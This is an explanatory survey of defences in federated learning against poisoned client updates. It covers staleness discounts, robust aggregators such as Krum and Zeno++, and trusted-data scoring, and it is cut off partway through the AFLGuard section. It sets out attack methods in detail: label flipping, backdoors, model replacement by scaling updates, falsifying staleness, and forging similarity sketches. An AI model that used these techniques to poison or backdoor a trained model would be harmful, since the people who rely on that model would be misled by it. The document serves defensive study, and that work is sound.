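# Robust aggregation of federated learning updates against poisoned contributions

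## Federated training, late updates and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that produced them. A phone maker can improve the model behind its keyboard suggestions without collecting what customers type, and several hospitals can train a diagnostic model together without sharing patient records. Each participant (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result (an update) to a central server, which merges the updates into a shared global model. Robust aggregation is the study of how to merge updates when some are bad, whether because a device is faulty or because its owner wants to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

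### One round of training

The method and its basic algorithm, federated averaging, come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters of the global model, the numbers that training adjusts. Each client runs gradient descent on its own examples: it moves the parameters, step by small step, in whatever direction lowers the model's error on those examples. Then it sends back the parameters it ended with, and the server takes a weighted average:

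$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ is the parameter vector from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the average. Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples and return values of 2.0, 3.0 and 7.0 for one parameter. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the next round starts with that parameter at 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.8.

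This is already a weighting rule, and it relies on each client to report $n_k$ honestly, because the server never sees the data. If the third client claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, its weight rises to 0.91 and the average moves from 2.8 to about 6.6.

Federated learning deliberately keeps raw data on the clients, where the server can't see them. An operator can also add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol (or a piece of protected hardware) that lets the server learn the combined update but nothing about any single one. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) treats this as a hard constraint on any defence. The privacy that protects honest clients also hides malicious ones from a server trying to detect them.

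Updates from honest clients also differ from one another, because each client trains on different data. One person's phone holds that person's photographs and turns of phrase, which do not represent the population's. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that the examples on different clients are not independent draws from one common distribution. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Review of Mathematical Optimization in Federated Learning*, identify five kinds: the inputs may differ, as handwriting does; the labels may occur in different proportions; the same label may go with different-looking inputs; the same input may carry different labels; or some clients may hold far more data than others. In each case, local training favours what suits that client, and the resulting update can point well away from the direction that would best serve the average across clients.

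### Three ways to time the merging

In this example, four clients fetch version 0 of the global model at minute 0. One stretch of local training takes client A 20 minutes, B 35, C 50 and D 90.

In synchronous training, which McMahan and colleagues assumed, the server waits for every client. It merges the four updates at minute 90 to produce version 1. By then A has sat idle for 70 minutes, B for 55 and C for 40. Slow clients such as D are called stragglers. Adding more clients does not solve the problem, and it brings diminishing returns. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, found that increasing the number of parallel clients from 100 to 1,000 cut the number of rounds by less than half.

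In asynchronous training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, and the client immediately fetches the newest version of the model and starts again, so nobody waits for slower clients. *Asynchronous Federated Optimization* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes FedAsync, an early version of this for federated learning, in which the server moves the global model a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each model it receives. However, an update may be based on an old version of the model. Client D, for example, fetched version 0 but submits its update when the global model is already at version 7.

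Buffered training is a compromise between the two. The server collects $K$ updates of any age, then merges them. The table shows the same eight arrivals under both schemes, with $K = 2$ for the buffer. Each pair of numbers gives the model version a client trained on and the version the server held when it merged the update.

| Minute | Client | Asynchronous | Staleness | Buffered, K = 2 | Staleness |
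|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 35 | B | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 40 | A | 1, 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 50 | C | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 60 | A | 3, 4 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 70 | B | 2, 5 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 80 | A | 5, 6 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| 90 | D | 0, 7 | 7 | 0, 3 | 3 |

Staleness, written $\tau$, is the difference within each pair: the number of versions the global model has moved on since the client fetched its copy. It counts versions and not minutes, so the same 90 minutes of work is 7 versions old under one scheme and 3 under the other. When clients send gradients (the direction and size of the step they recommend), the asynchronous server's rule is

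$$w^{t+1}=w^{t}-\eta\,g_i^{\,t-\tau_i}$$

where $\eta$ is the server's step size. The superscript on $g$ carries the difficulty: client $i$ worked out the step at the place where the model stood $\tau_i$ versions ago, and the server takes it from where the model stands now.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose algorithm FedBuff popularized buffering as a compromise, show that if the largest staleness without a buffer is $\tau_{\max}$, a buffer of size $K$ reduces it to at most $\tau_{\max}/K$, rounded up. For client D this bound is 4, and the staleness in the table is 3. *FedSpace* (2022), which deals with satellites that train between passes over a ground station, has a similar timeline in which a buffer of two reduces one satellite's staleness from 5 to 2. Nguyen and colleagues found that a buffer of ten worked well without tuning, and reported that FedBuff was up to 2.5 times as efficient as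 FedAsync. A buffer also makes secure aggregation possible again, because the server no longer has to see each update individually, as it must when it applies them one at a time.

### What an attacker controls

Attacks differ in what the attacker can touch and in what the attacker wants, and it helps to keep the two apart.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls only the training examples on some clients. Those clients run the prescribed training correctly, but on bad data. The simplest case is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of some examples. It requires no expertise or knowledge of the model. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested it with 50 clients on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, by relabelling dogs as cats. With 10% of the clients malicious, the share of dogs that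 the final model recognised fell by about 8 percentage points. With 30% it fell by 49.5 points, and with 40% the model recognised no dogs at all. Overall accuracy in the 40% case was still 74.4%, against 78.3% without the attack, so an operator who watched only that figure might have dismissed the drop.

In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the client's software, so the client can send any numbers as its update. In sign flipping, for example, the client computes an honest update and sends its negative, which pushes the global model in the opposite direction. Model poisoning is the stronger threat because the attacker can send any update that data poisoning could produce, and others too. In an intermediate case, which Pillutla and colleagues call adaptive data poisoning, the attacker reads each new global model and alters the local data in response, then trains honestly on the altered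 data. A client that may send anything, through malice or a hardware fault, is called Byzantine, a term from older work on unreliable computer networks.

An untargeted attack tries to raise the model's error on all inputs until the model is unusable, while a targeted attack tries to cause errors on particular inputs without affecting the rest. Label flipping has been classified both ways. Tolpegin and colleagues call their label-flipping attack targeted, but *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists label flipping among the untargeted attacks. The classification presumably depends on which labels the attacker flips.

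A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes a model give the attacker's answer when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The model behaves normally on other inputs. An attacker who controls only the data can plant a backdoor by adding examples that contain the trigger and have the wrong label, but ordinary averaging weakens the attack. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that aggregation cancels most of the contribution and the global model soon loses the rest. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) also cites evidence that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until the attack fails.

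An attacker who controls an update can offset the dilution from averaging by multiplying the update by the inverse of the weight it will receive. In an average of ten equally weighted updates, that means multiplying by ten. This method, known as model replacement, works best late in training, when honest updates have become small and the attacker's update makes up nearly all of the sum. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) judges it less realistic in deployed systems than a slower attack in which several clients send modest backdoored updates round after round. If a lone attacker tries the slower method, later training may gradually overwrite the backdoor.

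### Why servers reach for a median

In this example, ten clients each send an update to a model with a single parameter. Nine honest clients send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The tenth sends a value from the first column of this table.

| Tenth value | Mean | Median | Mean after dropping the highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
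| 1,000 | 100.9 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| −1,000 | −99.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The tenth client can set the mean to any value $U$ by sending $10U-9$, since the other nine values sum to 9. It can shift the median by at most 0.05, whatever value it sends.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single attacker can make any fixed linear combination of updates, including a weighted average, equal any chosen vector $U$, provided every weight is non-zero. If the attacker's weight is $\lambda$ and the weighted sum of everyone else's updates is $S$, the attacker sends $(U-S)/\lambda$ and the result is $U$. Cutting $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 means the attacker must send an update about ten times as large, which is no harder to send. A small weight therefore limits the damage only if something else limits the size of the update.

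Robust aggregators supply such a limit by replacing the average. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, as the last column above does with one value at each end. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both methods.

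The geometric median of the updates is the point $z$ that minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k\lVert z-w_k\rVert$, the weighted sum of unsquared distances to them. It stays bounded as long as the corrupted updates carry less than half the total weight. Pillutla and colleagues approximate it through repeated secure averages, so the server never sees an individual update, but this roughly triples the communication. Even corrupted clients must follow the aggregation protocol, because no rule built from secure averages is robust to a client that violates it.

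Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the received updates and discards the rest. With $n$ updates, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the score counted distances to all the updates, two attackers could work together to defeat it. One would send an enormous update to drag the centre of the whole set far away, and the other would send an update at that displaced centre, which Krum would then select. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so ten updates can include at most three attackers.

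None of this makes an attacker harmless. If five of the ten values above belong to the attacker, the median too goes wherever the attacker wants. Below that level some error remains. For a well-behaved class of problems Yin and colleagues show that, when a fraction $\alpha$ of $m$ machines is Byzantine and each machine holds $n$ examples, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

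$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

More machines shrink the second term but not the first. The constants that such formulas leave out can also be large in practice. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed updates to push the global model, in every round, against the direction it would otherwise have moved. Each push was limited, but the pushes added up. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate of a network trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75.

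### One update at a time

All of these rules judge an update by comparing it with others, but an asynchronous server often has no others because updates arrive one at a time. The median of one update is that update, and Krum needs at least five updates to tolerate a single attacker. Gao and colleagues treat this as the central obstacle for asynchronous defences. The server has to judge a lone update by other means, such as its age, or by comparing it with the same client's earlier updates or with the result of training on a small trusted dataset that the server holds.

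A server that waits to fill a buffer can again compare updates with one another, but the comparison offers less protection than in a synchronous round. In the timeline above, client A is one of four clients, so it would send a quarter of the updates in a synchronous round. Here it sends four of the eight, and a median is no longer robust when half of the updates are malicious. Limiting the fraction of malicious clients therefore does not limit the attacker's share of the updates, because fast clients report more often and an attacker can choose to be fast.

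Late updates can also make honest clients look malicious. Suppose the best value of a single parameter is 10, and the gradient at any point $w$ is $w-10$. A client fetches the model at $w=4$ and computes a gradient of −6, which would raise the parameter. By the time this gradient arrives, other updates have moved the parameter to 11, where a fresh gradient would be +1. A malicious client that flips the sign of a fresh gradient sends −1. Both clients' updates would now move the parameter further from 10, and the honest client's update is six times as large.

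Unusual data have the same effect even when every update arrives on time. Krum's proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, all computed in the same round, and non-IID clients violate the first assumption. If a client's users really do label things differently (the fourth of the five kinds of non-IID data that Yang and colleagues list), the server may be unable to distinguish that client's data from the data of a client that has flipped its labels.

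Late updates can also come from users with unusual data. McMahan and colleagues note that a phone's availability may depend on its owner, since speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones at different hours. A filter that rejects updates that are late or far from the majority could then remove most of one group's updates even when there is no attacker.

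## Discounting updates by age

An asynchronous server can measure the age of an update even when it has nothing to compare the update with, and the simplest weighting rules use age alone. In FedAsync, the early asynchronous method by Xie and colleagues, each client returns a complete model and the server mixes it into the global one:

$$w_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,w_{t-1}+\alpha_t\,w_{\text{new}},\qquad \alpha_t=\alpha\,s(\tau)$$

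The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the largest weight any update can receive. The staleness discount $s(\tau)$ equals 1 for a fresh update. Xie and colleagues tried three forms of it:

- constant: $s(\tau)=1$, so age makes no difference
- polynomial: $s(\tau)=(\tau+1)^{-a}$
- hinge: $s(\tau)=1$ up to a staleness of $b$, and $\dfrac{1}{a(\tau-b)+1}$ beyond it

In the polynomial form with $\alpha=0.6$ and $a=0.5$, an update at staleness 0 has a discount of 1 and a weight of 0.6. At staleness 3 the discount is $1/\sqrt{4}$ and the weight is 0.3. At staleness 15 the discount is $1/\sqrt{16}$ and the weight is 0.15. The table adds a steeper polynomial and the hinge that Xie and colleagues used for image classification.

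| Staleness | Constant | Polynomial, a = 0.5 | Polynomial, a = 2 | Hinge, a = 10, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.038 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Xie and colleagues split CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, over 100 devices and ran each experiment ten times. A discount always did better than a constant weight, with the hinge slightly ahead of the polynomial. Greater staleness slowed training, but even in the worst case FedAsync converged about as fast as federated averaging. They simulated lateness by drawing each update's staleness at random, up to a maximum of 4 or 16, so no device was consistently slow. The experiments therefore don't show how a discount affects the data of clients that are always late.

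### What the exponent trades off

A larger exponent $a$ makes training steadier but slower, because it removes more of the error that old updates bring in and also discards more of the work behind them. With $a=2$, an update only three versions old keeps about 6% of its full weight, so the training done by a client that is usually that late has little effect on the model.

*Asynchronous Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2022) gives a case where the steeper discount improved accuracy. Its 20 clients report to intermediate servers, which report to a central one, and both levels use the polynomial form. With an exponent of 1, accuracy fluctuated and never passed 55%. With 2 or 3 it passed 60%, with little difference between the two. Xie and colleagues got good results with 0.5. An exponent that works in one system is unlikely to suit another, because the same delay can amount to a different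 number of versions in each.

### How a buffer changes the rule

FedAsync clients return whole models, so a late one pulls the global model back towards the older version the client fetched. Suppose a parameter was 2.0 when a client fetched it, local training raised it to 2.5, and other updates have since taken the global value to 5.0. With a weight of 0.3 for the client's model, the server computes 0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 4.25, so the global value falls even though local training raised the parameter.

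FedBuff clients send only the change they made, here +0.5. The server collects $K$ such changes, discounts each by its age, and adds the average to the current model:

$$w^{t+1}=w^{t}+\frac{\eta_g}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{1+\tau_i}}$$

$\Delta_i$ is the change from client $i$, and $\eta_g$ is the server's step size. The discount is the polynomial form with an exponent of 0.5. *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2022) points out that FedBuff with $K=1$ is plain asynchronous training with no buffer.

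A larger buffer makes updates less stale, but the server changes the model less often. Nguyen and colleagues measured this tradeoff by counting client trips, in which a client downloads the model, makes a pass over its local data and uploads an update. On Sent140, a tweet sentiment classification task, reaching the target accuracy took 190,000 trips with a buffer of one, 124,700 with ten and 178,200 with a hundred. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the results for buffers of one and ten were too close to separate, and a buffer of a hundred took more than twice as many trips as either.

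With secure aggregation, the discount must be applied before the updates are summed, because afterwards the server has only the total. If clients apply the discount themselves, a malicious client can leave it out.

### The discount as a defence

An age discount limits the damage from late updates, whether they come from honest stragglers or slow, faulty devices. An attacker has no reason to be late, because a malicious client can skip the training that honest clients must do, fetch the newest model and return a prepared update within seconds, so its update gets full weight. Suppose a parameter stands at 2.0 and the malicious client returns 12.0. At staleness 0, FedAsync with the weights above moves the parameter to 8.0. At staleness 15, it would move it only to 3.5.

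The discount can even increase the attacker's share of the weight. Suppose a buffer of ten holds nine honest updates at staleness 8 and one malicious update at staleness 0. Without a discount, the attacker has 10% of the weight. FedBuff's discount cuts the weight of each honest update to a third, so the honest updates total 3, the malicious update stays at 1, and the attacker's share rises to 25%. If the server divides by $K$, as in the formula above, the malicious contribution stays the same size while the honest contribution shrinks. If it divides by the total weight instead, the malicious contribution becomes 2.5 times as large.

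A malicious client that does arrive late can use model replacement to cancel a predictable discount. To bring the parameter to 8.0 at staleness 15, it returns 42.0 instead of 12.0. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) tested this kind of boosting in ordinary federated averaging, and the global model adopted the attacker's false label for a chosen example. However, the boosted update looked unlike an honest one, so a server that examined updates individually could have detected it.

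A small weight limits an update's influence only if the update's size is also limited. One version of FedBuff, which adds differential privacy (a guarantee that the model reveals little about any one client), clips every update to a maximum length $L$. Before privacy noise is added, an update with staleness $\tau$ can move the model by at most $\eta_g L/(K\sqrt{1+\tau})$, so the limit at staleness 15 is a quarter of the limit for a fresh update. Nguyen and colleagues added clipping to protect clients from a curious server and did not test it against malicious clients.

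An attacker can also delay other clients' updates. In *FLINT* (2026), the attacker uses 5G radio signals to infer which kind of model the clients are training, then jams the uplinks of chosen clients. In synchronous training, the jamming stalled the round and so delayed training. In asynchronous training, it raised the model's test loss, and the harm continued after the jamming stopped. A staleness discount would reduce the error from delayed updates, but it would also let the attacker reduce the chosen clients' influence on the model without sending any updates.

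### Recording versions on the server

In the published FedAsync algorithm, the server sends each client the model and its version number, and the client returns that number with its result. The server subtracts the returned number from the current version number to get the staleness, so a client can misreport its staleness. A malicious client at staleness 15 can return the current version number and receive a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.15. A software fault could have the same effect.

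The server should therefore keep its own record of which model version it sent to each client. It can attach a random identifier to every task, store the client and model version with it, and look up the version when the result arrives. The server should accept each identifier only once, so that a client can't submit several results from one fresh download.

Logging which model version the server sent prevents a client from reporting a false date, but it doesn't show which version the client trained on. A client can download the newest model, ignore it and submit an update it prepared a week earlier, and the recorded staleness will still be close to zero.

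### Slow clients with rare data

Slow clients report less often, and an age discount also shrinks each of their few updates. This does little harm if their data resemble everyone else's, but the global model may hardly learn examples that only slow clients hold.

*FedStaleWeight* (Ma, Tu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which slow clients hold classes of data that fast clients lack. Ten fast clients took 1 to 2 time units per update and held only classes 4 to 9 of an image dataset. Five slow clients took 8 to 12 units and held classes 0 to 3. At those average speeds, the slow clients make up a third of the pool but send about 7% of the updates. FedBuff's discount would reduce their share of the weight to about 3%, although only they hold four of the ten classes.

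FedStaleWeight does the opposite and raises the weight of clients that are usually stale. If client $i$ sends updates at rate $r_i$ and the buffer holds $b$ updates, its expected staleness is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]=\frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{\sum_j r_j}{r_i}-1\right)$$

The fraction in brackets is the number of updates the whole pool sends while client $i$ produces one. Subtracting the client's own update and dividing by $b$ gives the number of new versions in that time. The client's share of all updates is therefore $1/(b\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]+1)$, so a weight proportional to $b\,\mathbb{E}[\tau_i]+1$ offsets the difference in speed. The server estimates each client's expected staleness from a moving average of its past staleness, then scales the weights in each buffer to sum to 1.

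Ma and colleagues compared this reweighting with unweighted buffered averaging on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using a buffer of five. With reweighting, accuracy rose faster and reached a higher level on both datasets. However, the set-up strongly favours reweighting because four classes exist only on slow clients, and the comparison did not include an age discount.

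The correction conflicts with a discount meant for safety. In this experiment the expected staleness is about 2 for a fast client and 14 for a slow one, which gives the slow client 6.7 times the weight. When one slow client shares a buffer with four fast ones, it controls 62.5% of that step. (Following the published pseudocode, which leaves out the factor $b$, would make it about 56%.) A malicious client in that position needs to multiply its update by only 1.6 to replace the whole step, compared with 5 under equal weights. The smaller boost is harder to detect with a size limit.

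Ma and colleagues consider clients that slow down on purpose. They model a client's influence as its weight per update times the frequency of its updates, and argue that in a large enough pool, slowing down reduces influence because the loss in frequency outweighs the gain in weight. That should discourage a client that wants lasting influence, but not a saboteur, who may need only one heavily weighted update late in training. Clients also report the version they trained on, and because older versions get more weight, a client can gain weight by falsely claiming an older version rather than a newer one.

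A weight based only on an update's age cannot both fall with age to limit errors and rise with age to protect rare data. A designer who wants both has to correct for client speed using another quantity, such as the number of updates each client has sent, and cap the weight that any correction can add.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

A version count also treats very different delays as equal. Early in training, five versions may take the model a long way, while near the end they may barely change it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *AsyncFedED*, replaced the count with the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the model the client started from and the current global model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Revisiting Gradient Staleness*, kept the structure of that rule and tried seven measures of distance $D$ in it:

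$$\gamma=\frac{D(w^{t},w^{t-\tau})}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert},\qquad \eta_i=\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\varepsilon}$$

The server multiplies the update $\Delta_i$ by $\eta_i$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall scale, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Wilhelm and Kao simulated 20 clients with non-IID data and average delays of 1, 3 or 5 seconds. They trained for 300 seconds and repeated each run ten times. The table gives final accuracy on Fashion-MNIST over the three delay settings.

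| Distance measure | Final accuracy, % | Largest standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Bregman divergence | 82.7 to 83.6 | 1.4 |
| Euclidean | 81.9 to 83.0 | 2.3 |
| Fisher information | 81.0 to 82.2 | 1.6 |
| Manhattan | 71.8 to 75.6 | 8.4 |
| Cosine | 42.7 to 65.3 | 28.2 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 37.2 to 60.0 | 26.9 |
| Hellinger | 46.1 to 49.0 | 28.1 |

Wilhelm and Kao recommend Bregman divergence, a family of measures that includes squared Euclidean distance. Its lead over plain Euclidean distance is under one point in every setting, smaller than the variation between runs. On a second task, predicting the next character in Shakespeare, they also rank Bregman first in the text, but what appears to be the matching table has Euclidean ahead, at 41% to 44% against 39% to 40%. The experiments show that a poor measure can ruin training, but they included no version-count rule,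 so they do not show that distance beats a version count.

Wilhelm and Kao did not test any of these rules under attack, and the formula is concerning because the update's length is in the denominator of $\gamma$, which makes a longer update count as fresher. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the server moves the model by $\lambda\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2/D$, so a client that makes its update ten times as long moves the model a hundred times as far. Under a version-count discount, the same change would move the model only ten times as far.

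Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FedPSA*, compare how the two models behave instead of where their parameters lie. The server gives every client the same small batch of inputs, which can be random noise. After training, the client estimates how much the error on that batch would change if each parameter were zero. It compresses these sensitivities into 16 numbers with a random projection that all clients share, and sends this sketch along with its update. The server computes the cosine similarity $\kappa_i$ between the client's sketch and the global model's own, and weights the updates in its buffer by

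$$\frac{e^{\kappa_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa_j/T}},\qquad T=5\,\frac{M_{\text{cur}}}{M_0}+0.5$$

$M_{\text{cur}}$ is the average squared length of the last 50 updates, and $M_0$ is the same average for the first 50. As updates shrink during training, $T$ falls and the weighting favors similar updates more strongly. Suppose one update in a buffer of five has a similarity of 0.9 and the other four have 0.1. At the start, with $T=5.5$, the most similar update gets 22% of the weight. With $T$ close to 0.5, it gets 55%.

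Lu and colleagues tested FedPSA with 50 clients on four image datasets, each at three levels of data heterogeneity. FedPSA had the highest final accuracy in nine of the twelve cases, and FedBuff had the highest in the other three. The largest gain over FedBuff came on CIFAR-100 with the most heterogeneous data, where FedPSA reached 26.7%, FedBuff 20.3% and FedAsync 12.2%. When they made client delays five times as long on CIFAR-100, FedPSA lost 1.2 points and FedBuff lost 2.4. The methods differed much less when most clients were fast and only a few were very slow.

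Similarity is nevertheless a weak guide to any single update. Across individual updates, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between similarity and the agreement of the client's and server's gradients on held-out data. The correlation rose to 0.76 only after they averaged updates in groups of similar $\kappa$. Similarity may therefore be enough to improve an average over thousands of merges, but a filter that used it to accept or reject individual updates would make many mistakes.

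Lu and colleagues report no test under attack either. FedPSA relies on clients to compute their own sketches, and a malicious client has the shared batch, the projection and a recent global model. It can therefore send a sketch of that model with a completely different update and score close to 1. It can also loosen the weighting for all clients by sending an unusually long update. If honest updates have shrunk until $M_{\text{cur}}$ is a tenth of $M_0$, then $T$ is 1.0, and a single update about seven times as long as the early ones raises it to 6.0. The server could prevent the false sketch by reconstructing each client's model and running the shared batch through it, but this would take extra computation and require the server to see every update individually.

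## Scoring updates on data the server trusts

A server with some clean data of its own can test whether an update improves the model by applying the update to a copy of the model and measuring the error on that data before and after. The update's age does not show this. The test requires two things that many federated systems lack: a clean dataset that resembles the clients' data (a trusted set) and permission to see each client's update.

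### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that the server would need to score. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original protocol, in which pairs of clients share random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose client A's update is 0.5, client B's is −0.3, and their shared mask is 7.1. A adds the mask and sends 7.6, while B subtracts it and sends −7.4. The server can add these to get the correct total of 0.2, but scoring 7.6 on trusted data would mostly measure the mask.

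The server can still score the total, but it then has to accept or reject all the updates together. If one update in a buffer of ten is malicious, the server must either merge it or discard the nine benign updates too. An attacker could spoil one buffer after another without being identified.

Fully asynchronous training avoids this conflict, because the server sees every update anyway and scoring them costs the clients no further privacy.

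*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) cites two partial solutions to the problem, PEAR and FedGT. PEAR computes similarities between encrypted updates. FedGT borrows from group testing, in which a tester checks overlapping groups and works out which member the bad groups have in common. Other defences run inside protected hardware such as Intel's SGX, according to *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026). In their basic form, however, the methods below all need access to each update.

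### From Zeno to Zeno++

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, introduced a score for synchronous training:

$$\text{Score}(g,x)=f_s(x)-f_s(x-\gamma g)-\rho\lVert g\rVert^2$$

Here $f_s$ is the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on a small batch of trusted examples, $x$ is the current model, $g$ is the client's gradient and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. The first two terms give how much the loss falls if the server applies the update. The last term, weighted by a small constant $\rho$, penalises large updates. The server ranks the round's updates by score, drops the lowest $b$ and averages the rest.

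Zeno needs only one honest client, provided $b$ is at least the number of faulty clients, whereas a median needs an honest majority. In the experiments, a batch of four trusted examples was enough. The server draws these examples after the updates arrive, so a malicious client can't tailor its update to them.

An asynchronous server has nothing to rank, so Zeno+ accepts an update if its score is at least $-\gamma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ sets how much harm the server tolerates. This is expensive, because the server must run the trusted batch through a modified model for every update. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, made the test cheaper:

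1. The server computes the gradient of the loss on its trusted batch, called the validation gradient $v$.
2. When an update arrives, the server rescales it to the length of $v$, keeping its direction.
3. It estimates the fall in loss from the slope at the current model, which gives a score of $\gamma\langle v,g\rangle-\rho\lVert g\rVert^2$. The inner product $\langle v,g\rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.
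4. If the score is at least $-\gamma\varepsilon$, the server takes the step. Otherwise it discards the update.

The server refreshes $v$ in the background, either when idle or after every $k$ model versions, rather than for every update. Xie and colleagues used $k=10$ and a trusted batch of 128, so the server processes an average of 12.8 examples per version, while a client processes 128 for each update.

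Suppose again that a single parameter has a best value of 10 and now stands at 11, so $v=+1$. An honest but late client sends −6, computed when the parameter was 4, and a malicious client sends −1. Zeno++ rescales both to −1. With $\gamma=0.1$, $\rho=0.002$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, both score −0.102, below the threshold of −0.01, so the server rejects them. Applying either update would move the parameter further from 10. The test does not use the sender's identity or the update's age, so it works with anonymous clients, unlimited staleness and any number of attackers.

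### How strict the test is

After rescaling, $g$ and $v$ have the same length, so $\langle v,g\rangle=\lVert v\rVert^2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The acceptance rule becomes

$$\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2\cos\theta-\rho\lVert v\rVert^2\ge-\gamma\varepsilon$$

and dividing by $\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2$ gives

$$\cos\theta\ge\frac{\rho}{\gamma}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

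The bound therefore depends on the length of the validation gradient, which usually shrinks as the model improves. With the published settings:

| Squared length of v | Lowest accepted cosine | Widest accepted angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 89° |
| 1 | −0.08 | 95° |
| 0.2 | −0.48 | 119° |
| 0.1 | −0.98 | 169° |

Below about 0.098, the server accepts an update in any direction, including the opposite of $v$. Random noise can be much longer and still pass. In a model with a million parameters, a random direction is almost at right angles to $v$, so its cosine with $v$ is close to zero and the update passes once its squared length falls below about 5.

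When the test accepts updates in almost any direction, only their rescaled length limits the harm. At a squared length of 0.1, an update that points exactly away from $v$ would raise the trusted loss by an estimated 0.01. The threshold caps the estimated rise from any accepted update at $\gamma\varepsilon$, also 0.01, but it doesn't limit how many such updates one client can send. If the damage raises the trusted loss, $v$ will usually grow and the test will tighten at the next refresh, but a backdoor that leaves the trusted loss unchanged won't cause this.

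A designer can keep the test equally strict throughout training by making $\varepsilon$ proportional to $\lVert v\rVert^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1\lVert v\rVert^2$, for example, the bound stays at −0.08. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero fixes the bound at 0.02, but the server would reject more honest updates.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ with 10 clients, 4 or 8 of them malicious. They set aside 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as the trusted set and divided the rest among the clients at random. In the main attack, malicious clients multiplied their honest gradients by −10.

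With four malicious clients, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than undefended training with no attack. With eight, it slowed further but still made progress, while undefended training failed. Xie and colleagues also trained a model on the 2,500 trusted images alone, tuning its learning rate for the best result. That model did much worse than Zeno++, so the server was also learning from the clients' data.

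In blocking malicious updates, the server also rejected about half of the honest ones. If all clients report equally often and eight of the ten are malicious, only about a tenth of the arriving updates are both honest and accepted. The rejection rate suggests that $v$ stayed fairly long for much of the training, since hardly any honest update would fail a bound of −0.98.

The conditions favoured the defence. A reversed gradient is the easiest attack for a test of direction to detect. The clients' data were also a random split of the same pool as the trusted set, so honest updates aligned with $v$ about as closely as they could.

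### AFLGuard

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, also have the server compute its own update from trusted data, but they test direction and length together. The server accepts a client's update $g_i$ only if it lies close enough to the server's update $g_s$:

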